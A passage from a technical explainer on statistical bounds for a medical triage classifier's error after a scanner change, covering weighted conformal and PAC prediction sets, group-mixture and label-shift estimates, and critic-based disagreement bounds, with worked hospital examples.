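where x is the new scan. The new scan's own share, w(x) divided by the same sum, goes to a score of infinity, because its true label is unknown and might fit worse than any seen so far. The threshold is the smallest value at which the shares of all scores up to that value add up to 95%.

In the example with clear and grainy scans, the weights of the old scans add up to 5,000. A new grainy scan has a weight of 2 and a share of 0.04%, which hardly affects the threshold. A scan with a weight above 263 has a share of more than 5%, which leaves less than 95% for the finite scores. The threshold is then infinite, and the set contains every label.

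With exact weights, coverage is at least 95% for any sample size. It can be well above 95% if one old scan has a large share of the total weight.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections, each with five features. They aimed for 90% coverage and created the shift themselves, so they knew the true weights. Over 5,000 random splits, average coverage was 82.2% without weights, 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights from a domain classifier. Logistic regression and random forests did equally well on average coverage as domain classifiers, but random forests sometimes produced much wider intervals. The test was favourable because the data had few features and logistic regression had the right form for the shift. The task was also to predict a number rather than a class.

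### What estimated weights cost

Lei and Candès (2020), in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects*, limit the damage from wrong weights. They wanted to predict how patients would have fared under a different treatment, which is also a covariate shift problem if the patients who received that treatment differ from the rest. If ŵ is the estimated weight and both sets of weights average 1 on the source,

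coverage ≥ target coverage − ½ × source average of |ŵ(x) − w(x)|

With the inaccurate weights from the previous section, 1.75 for grainy scans and 0.8125 for clear ones, coverage falls by at most 5 percentage points, so sets built for 95% coverage still have at least 90%. The actual loss is usually smaller, as with the weighted error, but the hospital can't compute either the loss or this limit.

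### Coverage on average and with high probability

The guarantees above are averages over possible calibration samples, the sets of labelled scans used to set the threshold. A hospital draws one sample and uses the resulting threshold for months. With 5,000 equally weighted scans and a 95% target, the true coverage is below 95% in about half of all draws, but below 94.5% in only about one in twenty. Weighting widens this spread. Tibshirani and colleagues found that the wider spread closely matched that of an unweighted method with as many cases as the effective sample size. With an effective sample size of 460, coverage is below about 93.2% in one draw in twenty.

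A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration sample, the prediction sets miss the true label in at most a chosen share of cases. Without a shift, the hospital can get this guarantee from the exact binomial limit. For 5% miscoverage and δ = 0.05, it picks a threshold at which the sets miss at most 224 of the 5,000 true labels, instead of the 250 that would be exactly 5%.

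Park and colleagues extend this to covariate shift with estimated weights:

1. Sort the scans into bins by the output of a domain classifier, and count the old and new scans in each bin.
2. Use the counts to compute an interval for each bin's weight.
3. For a candidate threshold, assign the highest weight in the interval to every old scan whose set misses the true label, and the lowest weight to every other old scan.
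4. Apply rejection sampling with these weights, then compute the exact binomial limit on the miss rate among the scans kept.
5. Choose the threshold with the smallest sets for which this limit is acceptable.

The third step covers every combination of weights within the intervals. For the hospital, the counts from the previous section give intervals of about 1.72 to 2.32 for grainy scans and 0.70 to 0.80 for clear ones. Suppose a threshold produces sets that miss 8% of grainy scans and 3% of clear ones. The miss rate on the new scanner is 5% with the true weights but 6.1% with the worst weights in the intervals, even before applying the binomial limit. The hospital would therefore have to enlarge its sets to certify a 5% miss rate.

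The intervals are valid only if the old and new distributions are each nearly constant within a bin. The number of bins needed to guarantee this grows exponentially with the number of features. Park and colleagues used ten bins in their experiments and acknowledge that there is no systematic way to choose the number of bins or the allowance for variation within a bin. *PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* notes that the problem is easier under label shift because there is only one weight per class.

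### Set sizes on image benchmarks

Park and colleagues tested their method on DomainNet, which has images in six styles and 345 classes, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. For DomainNet, they calibrated on all six styles and tested on one at a time, which guaranteed overlap. They allowed 10% miscoverage with δ = 0.00001 and used 50,000 labelled calibration images for DomainNet and 20,000 for ImageNet. The table gives the miss rate and the average number of labels per set over 100 trials.

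| Target images | PAC sets without weights | Weighted conformal sets | PAC sets with weight intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six styles (no shift) | 9.4%, 10.5 labels | 9.9%, 9.5 labels | 7.0%, 17.0 labels |
| Sketches | 14.2%, 13.1 | 11.6%, 18.6 | 7.8%, 40.3 |
| Paintings | 15.9%, 15.4 | 11.3%, 30.0 | 7.6%, 52.8 |
| Quick drawings | 6.9%, 5.9 | 9.7%, 3.8 | 6.7%, 6.1 |
| Photographs | 7.9%, 8.7 | 8.7%, 7.2 | 6.8%, 11.8 |
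| Clip art | 10.5%, 10.2 | 10.1%, 10.9 | 6.0%, 25.7 |
| Infographics | 36.3%, 36.4 | 11.4%, 165.1 | 7.8%, 216.4 |
| ImageNet, adversarial changes | 9.0%, 5.5 | 9.6%, 4.7 | 4.9%, 13.9 |
| ImageNet, synthetic corruptions | 12.7%, 9.3 | 11.1%, 67.0 | 6.1%, 35.8 |

Weighted conformal sets missed the true label more than 10% of the time on five of the nine targets, exceeding that level by at most 1.6 points. These rates are averages over 100 trials, so errors in the estimated weights are a more likely cause than unlucky calibration samples.

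The weight intervals kept the miss rate below 10% everywhere, but they made the prediction sets considerably larger. Even with no shift, the average set grew from 10.5 labels to 17.0. Park and colleagues also tried a cruder safeguard, which assumes that every miss could be as common in the target as the largest weight allows. This produced sets with every possible label on clip art, infographics and both ImageNet targets.

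### Doubly robust methods and later work

Qiu, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Prediction Sets Adaptive to Unknown Covariate Shift*, prove that prediction sets with a finite-sample coverage guarantee are uninformative when the covariate shift is unknown. Park and colleagues' guarantee is consistent with this result because it relies on the extra assumption about the bins. Qiu and colleagues instead give a PAC guarantee that holds approximately in large samples. Their method reached its intended coverage in several experiments and on data about HIV risk in South Africa.

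Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2022), in *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift*, aim for approximate coverage on average. They combine the weights with a second model that predicts the probability that the true label's score exceeds a given threshold. As with the doubly robust error estimate in the previous section, accuracy in one model can make up for errors in the other, so the coverage error can become negligible even if both models improve slowly as the data grows. Neither approach gives a hospital with 5,000 scans a limit that is certain to hold at that sample size.

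Pournaderi (2026) proves that, for a given calibration sample, part of the coverage shortfall of weighted conformal sets is unavoidable. This part grows with the spread of the weights and shrinks only in proportion to one over the square root of the sample size. Setting a suitably higher target coverage gives the method a PAC guarantee. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives the large-sample distribution of the coverage error when the weights are estimated, but only for weight models with a fixed set of parameters.

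*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* studies a more severe failure. When the target data contain many cases of a kind that is rare or absent in the source data, common estimation methods give those cases too much weight, and coverage can drop sharply. The paper's remedy uses the learned clipped weights described earlier and aims for slightly higher coverage.

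### Coverage within each class

High average coverage, like a low overall error, can hide poor results in one class. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, from July 2026, reports a real example with 65 classes of household and office objects. When a classifier moved from clip art to photographs, its prediction sets covered 98.1% of images overall but only 19.2% of those in the worst class. Setting a separate threshold for each class on the source data raised coverage in the worst class to 86.4%, but increased the average set size from 1.56 to 3.31 labels.

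Weights estimated from the inputs don't reliably restore coverage, especially when the shift isn't covariate shift. In simulations of pure label shift with a 90% target, these weights gave between 80% and 87% coverage in the worst class, compared with 89% for separate per-class thresholds set on source data. The weights are only valid if the probability of each label given the input stays the same, and a change in class frequencies generally alters it.

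The paper's answer is an audit with labelled target cases. For K classes, allowed miscoverage α and failure probability δ, the smallest number of labels per class that gives a finite threshold is

ln( δ / (2K) ) / ln( 1 − α ), rounded up

For the hospital's two classes, with α = δ = 0.05, the audit needs at least 86 labels per class. If a class has fewer, the audit has to include it in every prediction set. If 20% of new scans are urgent, finding 86 urgent ones means labelling about 430 scans.

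The minimum number of labels is also far too low to produce small prediction sets. In an action-recognition test with 60 classes and a 90% target, the audit needed at least 74 labels per class. With 79 labels per class, its sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary thresholds set on the same labels, and with 149 they were still 2.25 times as large. Ordinary thresholds lack the audit's high-confidence guarantee. They needed about 42 target labels per class to protect the weakest tenth of classes better than source thresholds did.

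The number of labels needed to find all the class thresholds to within a tolerance ε grows in proportion to K ln(K)/ε², so halving the tolerance takes four times as many labels. The paper proves that no method using a fixed number of labels per class can improve on this rate.

### From coverage to classifier error

Suppose the classifier is wrong about a scan. Either the set misses the true label, or it contains the true label. In the second case the set can't consist of the classifier's answer alone. Therefore

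target error ≤ miscoverage + share of sets other than exactly {h(x)}

A set counts as "other" if it is empty, has several labels, or contains only a label that the classifier did not choose. The hospital can count these sets without knowing any true labels. If miscoverage is 5% and the sets for 12% of new scans are "other", the error is at most 17%, before allowing for sampling error.

To allow for sampling error, the hospital could set aside 1,000 new scans not used to choose the weights or the threshold. If 120 of them have other sets, the exact binomial upper limit on the rate of such sets is 14.2% at δ = 0.025. Adding the 5% miscoverage allowed by a PAC guarantee at the same δ gives an error of at most 19.2% with probability 95%, if covariate shift holds and the weight intervals are valid.

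Coverage that holds only on average over calibration samples isn't enough for this calculation. A sample that happens to give a low threshold produces smaller sets and more misses, so the hospital would count few other sets just when miscoverage was above 5%.

The result is well above the 14.94% that the hospital got by weighting the classifier's mistakes directly. It is looser because it counts the classifier as wrong on every scan with an open set. If the classifier is wrong on half of that 12% of scans, its true error is 5% + 6% = 11%, not 17%. The hospital could avoid this looseness by making every set exactly {h(x)}. Miscoverage would then equal the classifier's error, which direct weighting bounds.

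*Backward Conformal Prediction under Covariate Shift* (Meghrazi and Li, 2026) fixes the number of labels per set and reports the miscoverage, instead of fixing the miscoverage and letting the set size vary. Under a mild condition, one version of the reported miscoverage equals the weighted share of labelled source cases that the sets miss. For sets of one label, this is again the weighted classifier error.

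Larger sets are more useful if the hospital can handle those scans differently. If the set is exactly {h(x)} and the classifier is wrong, the set has missed the true label, which happens on at most 5% of all new scans. If a radiologist reads the 12% of scans with other sets, the classifier's error on the remaining 88% is at most 5/88, or 5.7%, ignoring sampling error.

Average set size can't replace the count of sets that don't contain exactly one label. With 345 classes, the average can be 6.1 labels if about 1.5% of sets contain every label and the rest contain one, but also if every set contains several.

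### What the sets reveal about the weights

Turning the inequality around gives

share of other sets ≥ target error − miscoverage

If coverage holds, a large rise in error must be visible in the prediction sets. Park and colleagues' classifier was wrong on 71.3% of infographics, and its sets missed 7.8% of the true labels. At least 63.5% of the sets must therefore have contained a label other than the predicted one, which could be seen without knowing the true labels.

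Large sets can also come from the weights. If a new scan looks unlike anything in the archive, a good domain classifier gives it a very large weight, and the share at infinity then puts every label in the set. Wide weight intervals also enlarge the sets, as does a single extreme weight in rejection sampling, because the hospital then keeps very few scans. When Park and colleagues used uncalibrated weights without intervals, the sets for both ImageNet targets contained all 1,000 labels. In these cases the hospital has no grounds to rely on the classifier's single answer, though the classifier may still be accurate.

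The size of a set depends only on the scan, so the hospital can use it to check the weights. For a fixed threshold, the weighted share of old scans with two-label sets should match the unweighted share of new ones. If the shares are 7% and 12%, with 1,000 new scans set aside, the gap is too large to be due to chance, so either the weights are wrong or overlap fails. The domain classifier's output can also reveal a problem. The random forests of Tibshirani and colleagues put the probability of being new at exactly 1 in about 2% of cases, which would have made the weight infinite. They capped the probability at 0.99 to keep the weights finite, but a cap also hides this sign of a problem.

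Overall measures of weight quality are less informative, because Meghrazi and Li's miscoverage estimate depends only on the share of total weight that falls on missed cases. In one of their experiments, where the target contained more hard inputs than the source, calibrating the domain classifier reduced the mean squared error of the weights but made the miscoverage estimate less accurate.

Estimating weights from the classifier's sorted scores instead of from image features gave more accurate estimates of miscoverage on corrupted images and on a newly collected test set. The scores are easier to model because there are far fewer of them. But the method works only if, for images with the same sorted scores, prediction sets are equally likely to miss the true label before and after the shift. When a classifier stays confident on images that it now gets wrong, the estimate is too low. On the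 new test set, the estimates still tended to understate miscoverage.

Small sets therefore don't show that coverage has held. In *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift*, a change of sensor cut coverage to about half, and the sets from a single source threshold averaged 0.72 labels, so at least 28% were empty. Counting only large sets would have missed the problem, while counting every set other than {h(x)} would have caught part of it.

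## Bounds from error rates in known groups

Hospitals usually record facts about patients that help predict where a classifier fails, such as whether a patient came through the emergency department. If the classifier's error rate within each group defined by these facts stays the same, the hospital only needs the groups' new sizes to work out the overall error, not a weight for every scan.

### The mixture identity

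Let e_g be the classifier's error in group g, and let q_g be that group's share of the target. If every case belongs to exactly one group and the e_g are the same in source and target, then

target error = Σ q_g × e_g

This requires less than subpopulation shift, because the images within a group may change as long as the error rate doesn't.

Suppose that the hospital places the new scanner next to its emergency department, and that the machine produces the same kinds of images as the old one. Of the 5,000 labelled old scans, 4,000 come from outpatients and the classifier gets 200 of them wrong (5%). The other 1,000 come from emergency patients, and it gets 200 of those wrong too (20%). Emergency patients now make up half of all cases instead of a fifth, so the error is

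0.5 × 5% + 0.5 × 20% = 12.5%

To turn this into a bound, the hospital replaces each group's error with an upper limit and splits δ between the groups. At 0.025 each, Hoeffding's limits are 7.1% for outpatients and 24.3% for emergency patients, which gives a bound of 15.7%. The exact binomial limits are 5.7% and 22.6%, which gives a bound of 14.2%. Only the exact binomial bound is below the hospital's 15% limit.

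If the hospital has to estimate the group shares from its unlabelled scans, part of δ must also cover the error in that estimate. If 1,000 of the 2,000 new scans come from emergency patients and δ is split equally among the three counts, the emergency share could be as high as 52.4%, and the exact bound rises to 14.7%.

| What the hospital knows about the target shares | Hoeffding bound | Exact binomial bound |
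|---|---|---|
| exactly half are emergency patients | 15.7% | 14.2% |
| 1,000 of 2,000 new scans are from emergency patients | 16.4% | 14.7% |
| 100 of 200 new scans are from emergency patients | 17.6% | 15.6% |
| nothing | 23.9% | 22.2% |

The last row uses the highest limit of any group, since a weighted average can't exceed the largest value being averaged. Here δ doesn't have to be split among the groups, because the bound holds whenever the limit holds for the group with the highest true error rate. A rough idea of each group's share of cases is often enough to get a tighter bound. With the exact limits from the first row, the bound stays below 15% as long as emergency patients make up no more than 54% of cases, and the hospital can monitor that share without any diagnoses.

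### Unknown groups of a minimum size

Sometimes nobody knows which patients have become more common, but it is plausible that the new population resembles some part of the old one. Suppose that the target matches a subpopulation containing a share a of the source. The source error is then at least a times the target error, so

target error ≤ source error / a

In the emergency example, a is 40%. It covers all the old emergency patients, who are 20% of the source, and an equal number of outpatients. With the exact limit of 8.66% on the source error, the bound is 21.7%. The bound would fall below 15% only if a were at least 58%.

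This bound is loose because it allows the subpopulation to contain every scan that the classifier gets wrong. Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, consider only subpopulations defined by chosen attributes Z, such as age and type of admission. Let μ(Z) be the average error among patients with attributes Z. The worst subpopulation of share a consists of the patients with the highest μ(Z), and its error is

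the minimum over η of [ η + average of max( μ(Z) − η, 0 ) / a ]

If Z is only the type of admission, the minimum for a = 40% is at η = 5%, which gives 5% + (0.2 × 15%) / 0.4 = 12.5%. This equals the error on the actual target, because the hospital's new mix happens to be the worst one of that size. The same formula can be used to find the smallest subpopulation size for which the worst-case error stays within a chosen limit. For a 15% limit and these two groups, that size is 30% of the source, ignoring sampling error.

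With many attributes, few patients share the same Z, so μ(Z) has to come from a model that predicts the classifier's mistakes. Li, Namkoong and Xia fit this model on one part of the labelled data and use another part to correct the estimate, using the mistakes observed in the subpopulation predicted to be worst. If the model picks the wrong patients, the corrected estimate tends to be too low because it describes a subpopulation that isn't the worst. Their confidence interval is valid only for large samples. They also prove finite-sample limits, but these contain a constant whose value they don't state. Even if that constant were 1, one term would add more than 100 percentage points with 5,000 cases and a = 40%.

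In a test on models that predict doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, for 4,788 patients, the squared error in the worst 5% subpopulation was up to six times the average. A second test compared four classifiers of satellite images that were all about 60% accurate on pictures taken up to 2013. One of them, based on the image-text system CLIP, had a much lower loss in the worst subpopulations than the others. On images from 2016 to 2018 it was 56% accurate, compared with 51% to 53% for the others, and on those from Africa it was 38% accurate, compared with 31% to 33%. This is evidence that the method can rank models before a shift, but not that its worst-case figure exceeds the error after the shift.

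### Slices with noisy membership

Users can also define groups themselves instead of taking them from patient records. In *Mandoline* (Chen, Goel and colleagues, 2021), they write short rules, called slicing functions, that sort cases by properties likely to have shifted. A rule might check whether a product review contains the word "not". The method then weights labelled source cases by how much more common their combination of slices has become in the shifted data.

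The method ignores any input features the user leaves out, so a harmless noise pattern on every new scan doesn't affect the weights. Chen and colleagues simulated a feature that was present in every target case and rare in the source, and their method had a relative error of only 0.01. Leaving a feature out is safe only if it is unrelated to the classifier's mistakes, which the user has to judge.

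Rules also put some cases in the wrong slice. Suppose the hospital infers emergency admission from the referral text, and the rule is wrong for 10% of patients of each type. In the old data, 69% of the patients it marks as emergencies are emergencies, and the classifier is wrong on 15.4% of marked scans and 5.4% of unmarked scans. The rule marks half of the new patients, so the mixture identity gives an error of 10.4%, which is 2.1 points below the true error. The marked group's error has changed because 90% of its members are now real emergencies.

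If the hospital knows that the rule is wrong 10% of the time, and the rule's errors are unrelated to the classifier's, it can solve for the true group errors of 5% and 20% and recover the overall error of 12.5%. Mandoline makes a similar correction using error rates that the user supplies for each slice. Chen and colleagues bound the method's error by the sum of the relevant shift that the slices miss, mistakes in the supplied error rates, and sampling variation. Nobody can compute the first term from the slices because it depends on properties the user didn't think of, so in practice the method gives an estimate rather than a bound.

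Mandoline estimated accuracy well when the slices described the whole shift. In a test on photographs of faces, the share of blurry images rose from 1% to 30%. One classifier correctly labeled 97.5% of sharp images and 91% of blurry ones. Mandoline's accuracy estimate was off by 0.16 percentage points on average, compared with 0.53 for an estimate using weights from a domain classifier. On a comment-moderation task, replacing exact group labels with keyword rules did not make the estimate worse.

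A harder test used a classifier that judges whether one sentence follows from another. In the source dataset, SNLI, the second sentence follows in all but 1.7% of the pairs where it reuses only words from the first. In the target dataset, HANS, half of such pairs are exceptions. Chen and colleagues moved 1% of HANS into the source to create some overlap. With a single slice for reused words, the accuracy estimate was off by 16.9 points. Slices for likely exceptions, sentence structure and the classifier's uncertainty reduced the error to 5.9 points, and a slice based on a domain classifier reduced it to 0.6. They could see the improvement because they had the target labels, but a hospital without labels would have five different estimates and no way to tell which was closest.

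### Label shift as groups defined by class

Under label shift, the groups are the classes. The mixture identity still applies, but the hospital can't see a new scan's class, so it has to infer the class shares from the classifier's output.

Suppose that 1,000 of the old scans are urgent and the classifier misses 200 of them, while it wrongly flags 200 of the 4,000 routine scans. It therefore flags 80% of urgent scans and 5% of routine ones. If u is the new share of urgent scans, label shift implies

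share flagged = 0.80 u + 0.05 (1 − u)

If the classifier flags 850 of the 2,000 new scans, or 42.5%, then u = (0.425 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 50%. The error is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 5%, which is again 12.5%.

Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, extend this to any number of classes. They use the confusion matrix C, whose entries are the shares of source cases with each combination of predicted and true class. If w holds the ratio of target to source share for each class, and q holds the shares of the target that the classifier assigns to each class, then

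C w = q

and inverting C gives w. The classifier doesn't have to be accurate or have well-calibrated probabilities. Lipton and colleagues note that epidemiologists described a forerunner of this estimator in 1966. Maximum likelihood methods, which *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020) compares with the matrix approach, instead use the classifier's probabilities.

To get a bound, the hospital has to allow for error in its estimates of the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and the share flagged. With a third of δ assigned to each, the exact limits are 22.8%, 5.8% and 44.9%. The bound is the highest classifier error consistent with these limits, 15.1%. When the groups were visible and the other numbers were the same, the bound was 14.7%, so having to infer the shares is enough to push the bound above the hospital's maximum acceptable error.

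The estimate becomes unstable if the classifier barely distinguishes the classes. If it flags 30% of urgent scans and 25% of routine ones, the formula divides by 0.05 instead of 0.75, and a 3-point error in the share flagged becomes a 60-point error in u. The matrix C is then nearly singular, meaning one class's pattern of predictions is almost a mixture of the others'. Lipton and colleagues bound the squared error of w by an expression that grows with 1/σ², where σ measures how far C is from singular.

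If a classifier confuses some classes, one can use its probabilities instead of its final answers, or merge those classes. Merging leaves each class's share unknown, so a safe bound has to use the highest error among the merged classes. No method can separate classes if the inputs don't distinguish them. *Non-asymptotic analysis of label shift quantification* (2025) states the general requirement that no class's input distribution may be a combination of the others'.

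*PAC Prediction Sets Under Label Shift* puts an interval around each entry of C and q, then carries the intervals through the steps of solving the equations, and each step widens them. *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints* (Li, Han and Ma, 2026) avoids inversion by using linear programming to find the smallest and largest weight of each class among all w that fit the intervals. The resulting weight intervals are never wider than those from the earlier method. On synthetic data with at least 200 classes, the earlier method's intervals were typically almost 2,000 times as wide.

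Li, Han and Ma also tested a real shift, with driving images from Singapore as the source and from Boston as the target. Even with the true class weights, their prediction sets fell short of the intended 90% coverage, which suggests that objects in the same class looked different in the two cities. The sets built from whole ranges of weights did exceed 90%, but only because the ranges were wide enough to compensate for some of this difference. The ranges narrow as the sample grows, so coverage could fall below 90% with more data.

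The hospital can partly test for label shift without target labels. *Fisher consistency for prior probability shift* (2017) points out that, under label shift, different classifiers should lead to the same class shares. If the triage classifier implies that 50% of new scans are urgent and another classifier implies 30%, and chance can't explain the gap, the label shift assumption is probably wrong. Lipton and colleagues propose comparing the new inputs with the old ones, reweighted by class. Neither test can detect every problem. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), one tumour class could not occur under the target's annotation standard. The detection procedures missed this, and the information had to come from the dataset's documentation.

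### How stable the error within a group is

The bound of 14.2% leaves little room for the group errors to rise. If emergency patients make up half the target, a 1.7-point rise in their error uses up the margin below 15%. Published comparisons between hospitals rarely report error rates for matching groups, but some show how well a model's performance within a narrow group of patients carries over from one hospital to another.

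*ARMD-Predict* (2026) describes models that predict antibiotic resistance. Versions trained only on urine samples from Stanford inpatients performed unevenly on urine samples from inpatients at three other hospitals. In the largest drop shown, for vancomycin, the AUROC fell from 0.838 to 0.738. The AUROC is the chance that the model scores a random resistant case above a random susceptible one, so it doesn't depend on how common resistance is. Apart from sampling error, label shift therefore can't explain the drop. The distribution of scores within at least one class must have changed, even though the antibiotic, the type of sample and the inpatient setting were the same.

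Other models carry over well. *Transferable Self-Harm Surveillance from Emergency Department Triage Notes* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.985 at the hospital that supplied the final training data and, without adaptation, 0.990 and 0.985 at two others. A second measure, which unlike AUROC depends on how common self-harm is, fell from 0.887 to 0.816 at one of the other two. Training the final stage on that hospital's own data raised it only to 0.824, so the move between hospitals explains little of the drop.

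*Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) notes that tumours can look different across scanners and demographic groups, so there is more reason for doubt with medical images. The hospital can check for such changes by comparing the share of scans flagged in each group before and after the shift. If the classifier used to flag 30% of emergency scans and now flags 45%, something within the group has changed.

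The comparison has to happen group by group. According to *A generalized approach to label shift* (2025), class frequencies can change among patients with certain features while the overall frequencies stay the same. For instance, urgent cases might become more common among emergency patients and rarer among outpatients without changing the overall share of urgent cases.

A new group is easier to handle if the hospital can recognise its members. If 3% of new patients are children and the archive contains none, counting every prediction for a child as wrong raises the bound to 0.97 × 14.2% + 3%, or 16.7%.

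Coarse groups are a more common problem. They combine patients with different risks, whose proportions can change. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, write that recorded patient data rarely capture the real sources of variation in performance. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), groups that an algorithm found in chest X-rays and skin images differed more in performance than groups based on patient records. In *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (2026), most of the subgroups the method found in clinical risk models involved three or more interacting variables.

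However, finer groups contain fewer cases. *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021) reports imprecise results for patient subpopulations with few cases or few events. If the classifier misclassifies 4 of the 20 scans in a group, the exact upper limit on that group's error rate is 40%.

Dividing δ among many groups loosens the bound. Suppose the hospital splits its 5,000 scans into 20 equal groups, the classifier is wrong on 8% of each, and nothing has shifted. Adding up separate exact limits for the groups gives a bound of 14.0%. If the hospital knows each group's new share, it can instead weight each mistake by the ratio of its group's new share to its old one and apply the empirical Bernstein limit to the whole sample, which gives 9.2%. With only two groups, as in the emergency example, the separate limits give the tighter bound, 14.2% compared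 with 14.9%.

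## Training a critic to bound the error

Reweighting and grouping both require the hospital to describe how the new patients differ from the old ones. If it can't, it can ask how high the triage classifier's error could plausibly be. To find out, it looks for a simple rule for labelling scans that fits the old data but would make the classifier wrong on many new scans. It searches for such a rule by training a critic to agree with the classifier on old scans and disagree with it on new ones. Rosenfeld and Garg turn the result into an error bound, which they call Dis².

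### From the true labels to the critic

The disagreement discrepancy between two classifiers h and g is their rate of disagreement on target inputs minus their rate of disagreement on source inputs:

Δ(h, g) = dis_T(h, g) − dis_S(h, g)

It is negative if they disagree more often on the source. Now let g be y*, the rule that gives every scan its true label. A classifier disagrees with y* exactly when it is wrong, so

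target error = source error + Δ(h, y*)

This is always true but doesn't help yet, because Δ(h, y*) is just the unknown rise in error. Rosenfeld and Garg replace it with the discrepancy of a critic c. If Δ(h, c) is at least as large as the rise in error, then

target error ≤ source error + Δ(h, c)

and the hospital can measure everything on the right without a single new label.

They expect the critic's discrepancy to be large enough because training chooses the critic to make this particular classifier look bad, whereas nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. This condition would be guaranteed if the critic family contained y* and the search were perfect, but it is an assumption when the family is restricted and the search is imperfect.

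In *ODD*, Mishra and Liu (2025) derive a version for when the old and new labels follow different rules. They compare h with the classifier that has the smallest joint error, which brings λ back into the bound. The version above avoids λ only because its assumption directly limits the rise in error, whatever the cause.

### The theorem and its sampling term

Suppose that the hospital evaluates the bound on n_S labelled source cases and n_T unlabelled target cases, none of which it used to train the classifier or the critic. If the assumption about the critic holds, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

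target error ≤ observed source error + observed discrepancy + √( (n_S + 4n_T) ln(1/δ) / (2 n_S n_T) )

The last term comes from a single use of Hoeffding's inequality. Each old scan adds 1/n_S to the total if the classifier is wrong and the critic agrees with it, subtracts 1/n_S if the classifier is right and the critic disagrees, and otherwise adds nothing. Changing one old scan can move the total by up to 2/n_S, and changing one new scan can move it by up to 1/n_T. Hoeffding's inequality uses the sum of the squares of these ranges over all scans, which is 4/n_S + 1/n_T, and this gives the formula.

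Suppose that the critic disagrees with the triage classifier on 100 of the 5,000 labelled old scans (2%) and on 160 of the 2,000 new ones (8%). With δ = 0.05, the bound is

0.08 + 0.06 + 0.044 = 0.184

or 18.4%, which is above the hospital's limit of 15%. Without the sampling term the figure would be 14%, which would pass. But 14% is an estimate, since all three observed rates could be off by chance. Rosenfeld and Garg also tried leaving the term out, and the result was closer to the true error on average but fell below it much more often.

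The old scans contribute more to the margin here than the new ones, although there are more old scans. Doubling the labelled old scans would reduce the margin from 4.4 to 3.7 points, and doubling the new ones would reduce it to 4.0. To get from 14% to a bound below 15%, the hospital would need about 75,000 scans from each scanner.

Hoeffding's inequality is again looser than necessary when mistakes and disagreements are rare. The hospital could instead compute an exact binomial limit for each of the three rates, using a third of δ each time. This would lower the bound from 18.4% to about 16.6%, which is still too high. Three separate Hoeffding limits would be looser than either, with a combined margin of 7.2 points.

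### Why one classifier is easier to bound than a family

The 2009 bound of Ben-David and colleagues uses the largest change in disagreement rate, between the original and shifted data, for any pair of classifiers in a family. The hospital only needs to consider pairs that include its own classifier. Rosenfeld and Garg illustrate the difference with straight lines that separate circles from squares, but an example with a single feature is enough.

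Suppose old scans have brightness spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, new scans lie between 0.6 and 0.8, and every classifier in the family flags scans brighter than some cut-off. Classifiers with cut-offs at 0.6 and 0.8 agree on every old scan and disagree on every new one. The gap for this pair is 100 points, so the 2009 bound is vacuous. But suppose the deployed classifier has its cut-off at 0.4. A critic that disagrees with it on every new scan needs a cut-off of 0.8, so it also disagrees on the half of the old scans that lie between 0.4 and 0.6. The discrepancy is 100 − 50 = 50 points, and no other cut-off gives more. If the deployed classifier makes no mistakes on old scans, its bound is 50% before the sampling term.

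If the deployed classifier had its cut-off at 0.6 instead, the critic at 0.8 would agree with it on every old scan, and the bound would be 100%. This bound is reasonable because a true cut-off of 0.8 would then fit the old labels equally well, and the classifier would be wrong on every new scan.

A bound of 50% can still be too low. If the true rule flags only scans between 0.4 and 0.6, the classifier with a cut-off at 0.4 labels every old scan correctly but gets every new one wrong. No single cut-off can express that rule. Rosenfeld and Garg consider such a rule possible but unlikely, and their bound relies on this judgement.

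Holding the classifier fixed also reduces the sampling term. The 2009 bound has to hold for every pair at once, which added 40 points to the bound with 2,000 scans from each scanner, even for a family with one brightness cut-off. The critic bound applies to one classifier and one critic, both chosen beforehand, so its sampling term doesn't depend on the size of the family.

A critic can also serve as a domain classifier that labels a scan new if the critic disagrees with the triage classifier and old if it agrees. With equal numbers of old and new scans, this rule is right with probability (1 + Δ)/2, which is 53% for a discrepancy Δ of 6 points. A program that detects the new scanner's noise pattern might reach 90%, but the pattern raises the critic's discrepancy only if the critic can use it to change its predictions.

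An unrestricted critic could copy the triage classifier on scans without the noise pattern and reverse its answer on scans with it, which would push the discrepancy towards 100 points and make the bound vacuous. The family of critics therefore has to be limited, but it must still include a critic whose discrepancy is at least as large as that of the true labels.

### Choosing and training the critic

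Rosenfeld and Garg limit the family to linear critics on top of the network they want to evaluate. They keep the network fixed and train only a new final layer. Its input can be the network's features or its logits, the scores for each class before the network converts them to probabilities.

A network usually has far fewer logits than features, so a critic that sees only the logits has less freedom and tends to produce a smaller bound. Rosenfeld and Garg report their main results for logits, arguing that the logits of a trained network should contain most of what its features reveal about source and target. They also tried keeping only the directions in which the features vary most. With few enough directions, the bounds fell below the true error on many shifts. The triage classifier has only two classes, and so two logits, which leaves a linear critic little freedom. The features are therefore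 the more cautious choice for the hospital.

The critic needs its own training data. The hospital can take old scans from its archive, since the critic learns to match the triage classifier's answers and doesn't need diagnoses. But it also needs new scans beyond the 2,000 in the calculation. If it had to set aside 1,000 of those for training, the sampling term would rise from 4.4 to 5.2 points. Suppose that it waits until the new scanner has produced another 3,000 scans. The procedure is then as follows:

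1. Choose features or logits, and run the triage classifier on all the scans to record its answers.
2. Train linear critics on part of the archive scans and part of the 3,000 new scans, with many random starts and training settings.
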